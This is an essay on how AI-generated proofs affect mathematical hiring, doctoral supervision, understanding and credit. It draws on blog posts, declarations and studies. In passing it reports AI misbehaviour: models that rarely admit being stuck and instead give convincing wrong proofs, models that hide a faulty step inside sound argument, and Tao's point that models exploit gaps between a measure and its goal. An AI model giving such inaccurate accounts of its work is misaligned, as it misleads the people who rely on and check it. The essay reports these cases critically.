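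Goldberg writes that many young people are leaving the field, but gives no figures. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoc in India, worries that young people will turn away from the subject but doesn't know how many. None of these accounts includes figures for applications to doctoral programmes or withdrawals from them. Application figures could show little yet, because most students who started in autumn 2026 had applied before the unit distance result in May, and people are still applying for 2027.

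The evidence on jobs is also thin, and AI-generated proofs are only one of many influences on hiring. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports, from anecdotal evidence, that quite a few computer science departments are advertising several positions. Most of the hiring is at financially healthy universities, while many others have cut back or stopped. The post predicts that the strongest theory students will still find good positions but that the next tier may struggle. It also mentions visa policy, research funding and falling enrolment in computer science.

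Harvard paused hiring in March 2025, more than a year before the unit distance result. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the university's science departments are nevertheless looking for people who will apply AI to their work. Two of the searches are in statistics, which may help some mathematically trained applicants, but a student of group theory can learn very little from them.

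Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful about jobs. They expect universities to keep needing human teachers, and note that donors have endowed a noticeable share of posts specifically for mathematics, so universities generally can't use those posts for anything else. But departments can only fill them well if people keep training for them. *Lessons from Chess* (2026) warns that in ten years leading departments could be full of old people working on problems nobody cares about.

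### Judging fewer papers more closely

A group of theory faculty has published two recommendations for hiring departments. Committees should consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, which the candidate chooses, and any number of earlier ones. They should also test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands those works, for example through a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the work at a board and the committee can interrupt. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, mildly endorses this advice and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality over quantity.

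Committees have few other ways to find out what a candidate contributed. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so the order has never shown who did what. Many papers now include a statement on how AI was used, but Fortnow expects people to word these statements carefully, or even misleadingly, once jobs depend on them. Recommendation letters have long been too positive, and many now appear to be AI-generated.

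Some European institutions already limit how many papers they consider. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. The German and Dutch research funders, DFG and NWO, also judge applicants on a few publications. Huiberts argues that such limits lead people to concentrate on their best work, because a fourth paper doesn't count.

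Huiberts also says that Europe has solved the hiring problem, which seems too optimistic. A limit on the number of papers discourages applicants from producing dozens with AI, but they could still use it to produce three impressive ones. A committee has to question applicants to find out whether they understand their papers.

The July date also puts people who began research in September 2026 at a disadvantage. It makes sense not to limit older papers, because a theorem from 2023 is better evidence of its author's ability than one from 2027, but these new researchers have no older papers and will compete for years with people who do. One survey respondent complained that senior researchers don't realise how privileged they are to have proved their expertise before AI.

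Questioning candidates also takes time. If a department receives 300 applications and interviews six people, it rejects the other 294 on written evidence alone, and the committee may still be tempted to count papers at that stage. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research, but suspects that departments would be uneasy about using one.

In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, urged committees not to wait for the whole profession to agree. Harlev wanted this year's job listings to name the activities that a department expects to stay valuable, so that applicants know what counts. Some committees have described their own changes on the same blog, Proofs and Prompts. Harvard CMSA suggests changes to hiring and review that departments can make immediately, and acknowledges that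 many of its proposals may temporarily mean more work for faculty.

Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring and graduate education to rely more on sustained mathematical interaction, including talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. They criticise an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians gain standing by being first and by having long publication lists. Their training plans include research labs where people think about problems together, use AI carefully and check its output.

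Months of conversation are much harder to fake than recorded talks like those STOC requires, and would work well for judging a department's own students. But a department usually sees an outside applicant for only a day or two. To judge applicants by longer acquaintance, it would have to rely on recommendation letters, which Fortnow distrusts, or hire people it already knows.

### What a supervisor can offer

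*Hostages* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, ends with a list of "exercises" for the profession. One is to work out how to supervise a PhD thesis. Supervisors have at least three options, and a student could try more than one over four years.

Supervisors can look for problems that AI can't yet solve. The student then gets the traditional training and a result that is clearly their own. OpenAI's model produced results for only about one in eleven of the problems it tried before the October release, so plenty should be left. But OpenAI gave only the number of problems attempted, so supervisors can't look up which ones the model failed to solve, and a newer model may solve them before the student does.

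Experts are also poor at predicting which problems are safe from AI. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in January that the Unique Games Conjecture would take another ten to twenty years. Goldberg thinks really deep problems, which AI can't yet approach, are likely to take decades, which is longer than a PhD student has.

Students could pose their own questions instead. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) calls for graduate courses to give more weight to posing problems, communicating ideas and criticising arguments. Nobody can run a model on a question before someone thinks of it, but once a student asks it in public, a model may answer it quickly.

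A doctoral student could also write a thesis that explains a machine-generated proof. There are hundreds to choose from, and each needs someone who knows it. Explaining a proof can lead to new mathematics, as it did for Lei and Ren, whose work on Navier–Stokes produced a simpler proof. But a student could pick a proof that soon becomes obsolete. Anyone who began a thesis on 20 November about Levent Alpöge's 17 million lines of code would have seen a version about 58 times shorter within ten days.

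AI can also write explanations. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. A clear thesis is therefore weak evidence that its author understands the proof, and examiners would have to question the student about it. Students can prepare for that by regularly explaining to other people the mathematics they are learning, a practice that *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) recommends.

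It is less clear that this work would lead to a job. One survey respondent found it hard to imagine anyone funding it on a large scale, and thought most of the people promoting it already had tenure. Another did not expect to enjoy a job that consisted only of explaining proofs.

Supervisors could also ask students to work without AI for a year or two. They could then assign problems that AI can solve. The respondent who began with tedious calculations wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects even if ChatGPT could do them. Mathematicians disagree about whether people need to struggle with a problem to understand it, but some students have noticed a drawback to avoiding the struggle. One who sometimes asks AI to go through an argument step by step finds it harder each time to work through one alone.

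A supervisor can't easily enforce such a rule, and students who follow it may fall behind. One respondent who avoids AI sees other students publish more, and another has an adviser who expects heavy use of it. A third would keep to strict limits if the whole field agreed on them, but feels pressure to use AI while competitors do. If committees counted only three recent papers, a slow start would matter less, because a student who published nothing for two years could still have three good papers by the end.

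A group of researchers in symplectic geometry has given less strict advice to PhD students and supervisors. As Torres (2026) summarises it in *No. 031*, researchers should keep control over which questions matter and verify all AI-generated results themselves. Beginners may not know enough to do either. *The Dialectical Theorem* suggests that human teachers can help by showing graduate students how to use AI more critically. For example, a supervisor could give a student a machine-written proof with a known mistake and ask the student to find the mistake and repair the argument.

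## The arguments for and against optimism

In late October 2026, mathematicians filled a lecture hall at the Royal Society in London to discuss AI, and more than 750 people joined online. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Ben Green of Oxford, who convened the meeting with Jon Keating, opened it by saying that mathematics might have a golden age ahead but that much of what mathematicians valued was under threat.

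Many people agree with only half of that view. Slijepcevic (2026), in *Letter to young mathematicians*, calls the upheaval creative destruction and thinks mathematicians have never been more needed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student is heartbroken about leaving academia. The student doesn't mind that AI is better at mathematics, but thinks the profession is turning into something "alien".

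People disagree partly because they treat three questions as one: whether people can understand the proofs that AI systems produce, whether anyone will reward them for doing so, and whether it matters if they don't. Someone could believe that a good specialist can understand any of the results OpenAI released in October, and still expect nobody to be paid to read most of them.

### The medallists' declaration and Gowers's reply

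On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks, and often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. The medallists conclude that the companies' goals are severely misaligned with those of mathematicians, and that ever faster production of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". More than 7,200 people had signed within five days.

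Tao had made a more general version of this argument in August, based on Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but they also want to build theories, train students, sustain a community and create things of lasting beauty. Progress on one of these aims used to bring progress on the others, so the number of solved problems was a fair guide to all of them. Tao also argues that AI will push this measure unusually hard, because generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to track, and because companies profit from achievements they can quote. He concludes that progress on one aim will stop bringing progress on the others unless mathematicians spell out the neglected aims and change what they reward.

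Kevin Buzzard found that some of the Lean code in OpenAI's October release did not even state the main theorem of the paper it came with. Counting the papers with Lean code would therefore have overestimated how many theorems Lean had checked.

The unit distance result is the best evidence for optimism. It was also a company's demonstration of what its model could do, but within two months mathematicians had simplified the proof, explained it and used its idea elsewhere. So a result meant to show what a model can do can also help mathematicians understand more, though this may depend on the proof being short enough for an expert to study over a weekend.

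M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, has a different complaint about the declaration. In a reply on Proofs and Prompts, Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at it. Doğan thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand new rewards. The criticism is fair, but it supports Tao's argument, since it means mathematicians had turned the measure into a target before the machines arrived.

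Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want understanding and use problems to reach it. He thought the declaration implied that many mathematicians, including him, had the wrong temperament. He also feared that the community would become bitterly divided, and stressed that he was not setting up an opposing camp. He disclosed that OpenAI gives him free access to its models but has never paid him. AI has removed a main motivation for his own research group, which tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, notes that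 he questions rules that reserve all credit for humans but also warns about the loss of expertise and mathematical culture. His objection concerns what mathematicians ought to want, so it doesn't refute Tao's prediction. If a company solves the problems first, people who love solving them may lose even more than those who mainly want understanding.

### Whether people can understand the proofs

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. He argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed what they count as understanding, as they moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, and no individual has fully absorbed the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Nguyen concludes that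 AI-generated proofs continue this history. Interpreting one may take "a village of mathematicians", as it did for some human proofs.

Gamburd argues that when mathematicians trust a proof they haven't read, they rely on the fact that anyone with the right training could have the argument explained to them. If a proof were too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime, nobody could get that explanation. He adds that at least one person understood the strategy behind each of the earlier computer proofs, including those of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. He expects AI systems to produce unreadable proofs before long, because their training rewards proofs that pass a proof checker, whether or not people can read them.

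In November, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked like the first of these. Within ten days, Luke Sernau and colleagues had cut it from 17 million lines to about 300,000, so its original length was a poor guide to how much a reader would have to absorb. This supports Nguyen's argument, though it isn't yet clear that anyone can follow even the shorter version from beginning to end. The classification supports it less than he suggests. Daniel Gorenstein announced that its proof was complete about two decades before anyone published a missing part of more than a thousand pages, and mathematicians in other fields cited the theorem in the meantime.

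Speed may be the main limit on how much AI-generated mathematics people can understand. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow students who could understand new mathematics but needed much longer than the quickest students. Almost all of these slower students gave up on research. Sahai thinks every mathematician is about to learn how they felt, because AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas as well as impressive calculations. Slow readers can still understand any particular proof, but they have to choose which ones to read, and in a field with twenty specialists, most proofs may never be chosen.

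### Whether AI can explain its own proofs

Doğan also asks why people assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without learning to explain them. Optimists argue that AI systems can already shorten proofs, rewrite them and answer questions about them, and that they are improving quickly. If so, readers will be able to get a patient explanation of any proof, however strange.

Most of the evidence comes from individual mathematicians. Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz needed GPT-6 Astra to make sense of OpenAI's Unique Games paper. She was soon giving talks on the proof, so the model probably did help her. But she also studied the proof with other specialists, and her years of work on the conjecture would have helped her notice when the model gave a bad answer.

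Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, also finds AI models useful for explaining unfamiliar mathematics. He thinks much less of their longer writing, which spends several paragraphs on elementary details and hides the key point in a passing phrase. He worries most about passages where a model slips in an extra hypothesis or uses a theorem that doesn't apply, because it can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics. Idrissi asks two or three other models to look for errors and then reads the argument himself. He doesn't count agreement between models as confirmation, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

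Google DeepMind gave an AI research assistant to a small number of mathematicians. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that some used it to navigate scattered literature and obtain proofs, while others found it less effective. The paper describes selected successes, so it doesn't show how often the assistant helped.

In *IMProofBench* (2025), experts who graded AI answers to research-level problems found fundamental misunderstandings in 10 per cent of them. The models almost never admitted to being stuck and instead offered convincing but wrong proofs. Models have improved greatly since then, and Lean can now catch a false proof. But Lean doesn't check an explanation in prose, so a reader who asks a model why a step works could still get a confident wrong answer. An explanation may also describe a different argument from the one Lean accepted, as parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper do.

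An experiment from November suggests one reason AI-written proofs are hard to read. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could use only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. The team then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

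The similarity score for two proofs is the number of items that both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites items 1, 2 and 3 and the other cites 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share two items out of five, so they score 0.4. Separate runs of the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.68 against one another on average, but only about 0.37 against Heath. About 40 per cent of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. The models tended to build arguments up from the foundations where Heath's text cites a more advanced proposition, so a reader who already knows that proposition has to follow several steps instead of one.

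Li and colleagues also found that Opus was more likely to take a different approach from the human proof when that proof was long. It did so for 10 per cent of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69 per cent of those with the longest. If this pattern holds in research mathematics, AI proofs will be least familiar for results with long proofs, which are the ones readers need the most help with.

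That condition is doubtful, because Euclid's propositions are elementary and proofs of them were very likely in the models' training data. Heath also leaves many obvious assumptions unstated, which accounts for some of the difference. About two-thirds of the Opus proofs followed the same logic as Heath's and differed only in the level of detail in their citations. The team studied how models write proofs and did not study how well people understand them.

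A more direct test would be to give two groups of specialists a hard proof, let only one group question an AI system about it, and examine both groups a week later. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The existing evidence suggests that AI explanations help people who know enough to catch mistakes, but there is much less evidence about newcomers. Newcomers might benefit from following the practice of Martin Hairer, who, according to *From Solvers to Research*, traces the sources of AI-assisted work, checks it adversarially and rewrites it in his own words.

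### Whether people need the struggle

Some mathematicians think people can't understand much without the effort of rewriting an argument. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another of the medallists who signed the declaration, argues this using the example of a conjecture he failed to prove.

The conjecture concerns an endless three-dimensional grid of pipes, each open with the same probability p and otherwise blocked. If p is small, water poured in at one junction can reach only a limited region. Above a critical value of p, it has some chance of flowing infinitely far. The conjecture is that this chance is still zero at exactly the critical value.

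Duminil-Copin (2026) recalls in *Care for a little more AI?* that he returned to the conjecture regularly early in his career. He met Vincent Tassion, his main co-author in percolation, because both were attempting the same simplified version of it. He began working with Michael Aizenman on a similar question about the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. The two of them answered it with Vladas Sidoravicius, reviving a technique that Aizenman had helped develop in the 1980s. Mathematicians later solved many other problems with the technique, and many people now use it.

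His failed attempts brought him collaborators, techniques and theorems. If a machine had proved the conjecture first, he might have had no reason to try. He therefore doubts that mathematicians should welcome a rapid supply of AI-generated proofs, although he thinks it would be absurd to deny their benefits for problems with urgent applications. He expects AI to prove the percolation conjecture before people do. ChatGPT Pro had already solved another hard percolation problem in April, which some of his colleagues found painful.

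A story Gowers tells about his childhood supports only part of this argument. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next differences are all 6. He discovered that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you always reach n!, which is 6 when n is 3. This didn't prove the theorem, but when he later learned about polynomials at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

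Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so people can evidently learn from struggling with a problem that somebody has already solved. But Gowers didn't know about Euler's proof, and nobody was going to judge him by the result. A doctoral student who knows that a model can produce the answer in minutes needs a lot of self-discipline to work on the problem for a year without asking it. Duminil-Copin also met Tassion because the problem was still open, and researchers seldom travel to meet others working on the same exercise.

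His evidence is also one-sided, as he is among the most successful mathematicians of his generation. Others have presumably spent years on the same conjecture and gained very little, and AI could spare them some of that time. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026), who is otherwise critical, thinks that a student can now use AI to test in an afternoon an intuition that once took months to test. He considers finding out that one had asked the wrong question to have once been the most time-consuming lesson in a mathematical education, and thinks it now takes almost no time. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly says that AI lowers "the cost of curiosity". Students who use AI this way still have to struggle, but they can put that effort into a better question.

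### Whether anyone will reward the work

Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant. Journals, prizes and promotion rules developed when proofs were scarce. If these institutions don't change, he expects "proof indigestion", in which unverified proofs pile up, then verified proofs that nobody has written up readably, and then published papers that nobody has worked into the theory of the field.

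The same abundance could also be good for mathematicians, because if AI systems find and check more proofs, people can spend more time on exposition and canonicalisation. But they will do that only if it helps their careers, so Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. David Bessis makes a related complaint that mathematicians are rewarded mainly for proving theorems.

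Tao recommends that authors disclose their use of AI, make papers easier to review, keep credit and responsibility with people, and try to find and cite the sources of AI-generated ideas. These recommendations come from the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. He suggests that journals might use AI to filter out papers with missing attributions or incoherent exposition, but doesn't think it can replace human referees. He would restrict students' use of AI quite tightly.

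He also proposes that authors not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under this rule, a proof that nobody can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. STOC's recorded talks are a mild version of this rule.

Applying the rule strictly would have caused a problem with the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge could not have given such a talk on the whole proof in November, so he would have had to keep the code to himself. Other people were able to shorten, map and explain the proof only because he released it. The rule makes more sense as a condition for journal publication or a prize than for making a proof public. The Clay Mathematics Institute is already doing something similar by withholding its million dollars until mathematicians understand the proof.

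In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that mathematicians define what counts as a "motivated explanation" and give new and compelling ones the kind of credit that proofs of open problems have had. That would help people like Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, who spent the autumn explaining someone else's Navier–Stokes proof. It would also be open to Goodhart's law, because AI systems can write explanations too, and a university that started to count them would soon receive a great many.

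In *Slow Maths*, Isabelle Gallagher (2026), the head of the French Mathematical Society, blames mathematicians for much of the present system. She recalls that they treated colleagues as heroes for technical skill and long publication lists, and gave ever larger prizes to a few people. She compares the use of AI to doping. The comparison helps explain why individuals can't easily fix the problem, since an athlete who stops doping while rivals continue will probably lose.

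Rewards also cost money, and Collas argues that the burden of AI-generated proofs falls on the wrong people. Machines can now establish fairly cheaply that a proof is correct, but researchers still have to read it, repair it, connect it with other work and teach it, which can take years. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a company's activity imposes on others. Collas wants funders to support lasting structures that bring mathematicians and companies together, because grants for separate projects mainly reward what is easy to count.

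A few organisations have started to pay for work that explains proofs. OpenAI has promised money for workshops, and Buzzard's grant supports a readable account of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though Anthropic has already formalised a proof. These efforts are small compared with the 719 manuscripts from October. Tao's optimistic case depends on people being paid to explain proofs, which will remain rare until universities start hiring them to do it.

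### Whether it matters if nobody understands

Collas calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its "residue". He argues that people build this understanding by working through ideas, which no machine can do for them. On this view, a machine's proof adds nothing to the field's understanding until somebody has worked through it. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further, arguing that even a sound AI-generated proof has value only insofar as it stimulates mathematicians to think.

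That is too strong. As Idrissi points out, knowing that a statement is true can be very valuable even if its proof explains nothing. Mathematicians could use the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain Alpöge's proof of it. The Unique Games theorem gives people a reason to stop looking for a fast method of placing cameras at junctions with a guarantee better than twice the minimum. Collas is right that mathematicians had learned little about why these results are true, but people also want other things from mathematics.

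Nguyen calls understanding a luxury "in some sense", comparing it to finding one's longitude at sea, which used to be a major scientific problem and which anyone can now do with GPS and no expertise. The analogy leaves out the engineers who built GPS, who had to understand a lot of mathematics and physics. Tao makes this point about applications in general in Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He says that engineers and physicists aren't going to dig through the latest papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, so they need theories already organised by somebody who understands them.

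In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematics should serve to increase public knowledge and understanding rather than to give researchers a rewarding experience. If AI can solve an important problem sooner, he argues, anyone who opposes using it has to show how the public benefits. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure because they value the experience of running experiments. If mathematicians reply that their problems aren't important in that way, that raises the question of why the public should pay for their work.

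The problem with this comparison is that a drug can cure a patient who doesn't know how it works, whereas many theorems in pure mathematics benefit the public only through people who can explain them or build on them. Juhász partly allows for this, since he is defending proofs that people can check and read. His argument therefore fits the unit distance proof better than 17 million lines of Lean without comments. It is also an argument against banning AI, and many of the critics don't want a ban. They only want to change what mathematicians reward.

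He expects solved problems to lead to deeper questions, as they always have. One of the October results is an example. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable table of ordinary bits. OpenAI's model proved that it could, though most experts had expected the opposite. The paper gives no efficient way to construct the table. Whether one exists is a new question, with possible consequences for the study of black holes. Aaronson listed the result among the "treasures from Aladdin's cave", and Moshkovitz, who had just seen a machine reach her own main goal, thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

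People who enjoy learning have more to learn than they had a year ago. This is less comforting for people who want to answer the new questions themselves, since the next model may answer those too. Henry Wilton's complaint that OpenAI had used up hundreds of problems at once still stands, because nobody has shown that mathematicians can find good new problems as quickly.

### Who chooses the problems

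Some critics fear that companies will decide what mathematicians work on. A few companies own the strongest models, and they choose which problems to attempt and when to announce the answers. Mathematicians then have to respond by reading the proofs or abandoning projects that the companies have finished. The anonymous doctoral student found it frightening that a company could disrupt a whole discipline so quickly. Collas adds that free access to a company's models makes researchers dependent on the company, which can withdraw that access.

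The clearest example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI took up because of a rumour. Some specialists in fluid dynamics then spent the autumn working through OpenAI's proof.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) replies that aiming AI at famous problems is not in itself the harm. Anyone with access to the models can do it, so it will happen whether or not mathematicians approve. The October results support this, because many university departments could afford the computing for a typical one. But the Navier–Stokes proof cost far more, and outsiders couldn't use the model that produced it and the October results. The company gets to the famous problems first, though independent researchers may be able to do the same kind of work later.

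Mathematicians have also let outsiders influence their agenda before. Gallagher recalls that they were "amused or even flattered" when a foundation offered dollar prizes for a short list of problems. That list helped make Navier–Stokes an attractive target for OpenAI.

Collas points out that anyone can check a published proof without asking permission, whereas in most sciences outsiders need a company's data or equipment to test its claims. This protection meant that volunteers could confirm Alpöge's result without relying on Anthropic. He suggests further questions to ask about any announcement, including who chose the problem and when, and whether it names someone mathematicians can question. OpenAI's October release did not name anyone.

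Gamburd thinks mathematicians have more power than they realise. A company wants journals, prize committees and specialists to accept its results as mathematics, and at least two companies are competing for that acceptance. He advises the community to cooperate with whichever company respects its practices and to refuse the others. So far, OpenAI has followed some of the recommendations from the advisory group AGMAI, but it still released everything at once from a model that nobody else could use. Mathematicians can withhold a prize or a place in a journal, but they would find it much harder to withhold belief. If a company proved the Riemann hypothesis, a number theorist who needed the result would be unlikely to keep treating it as unproved because of how the company behaved.
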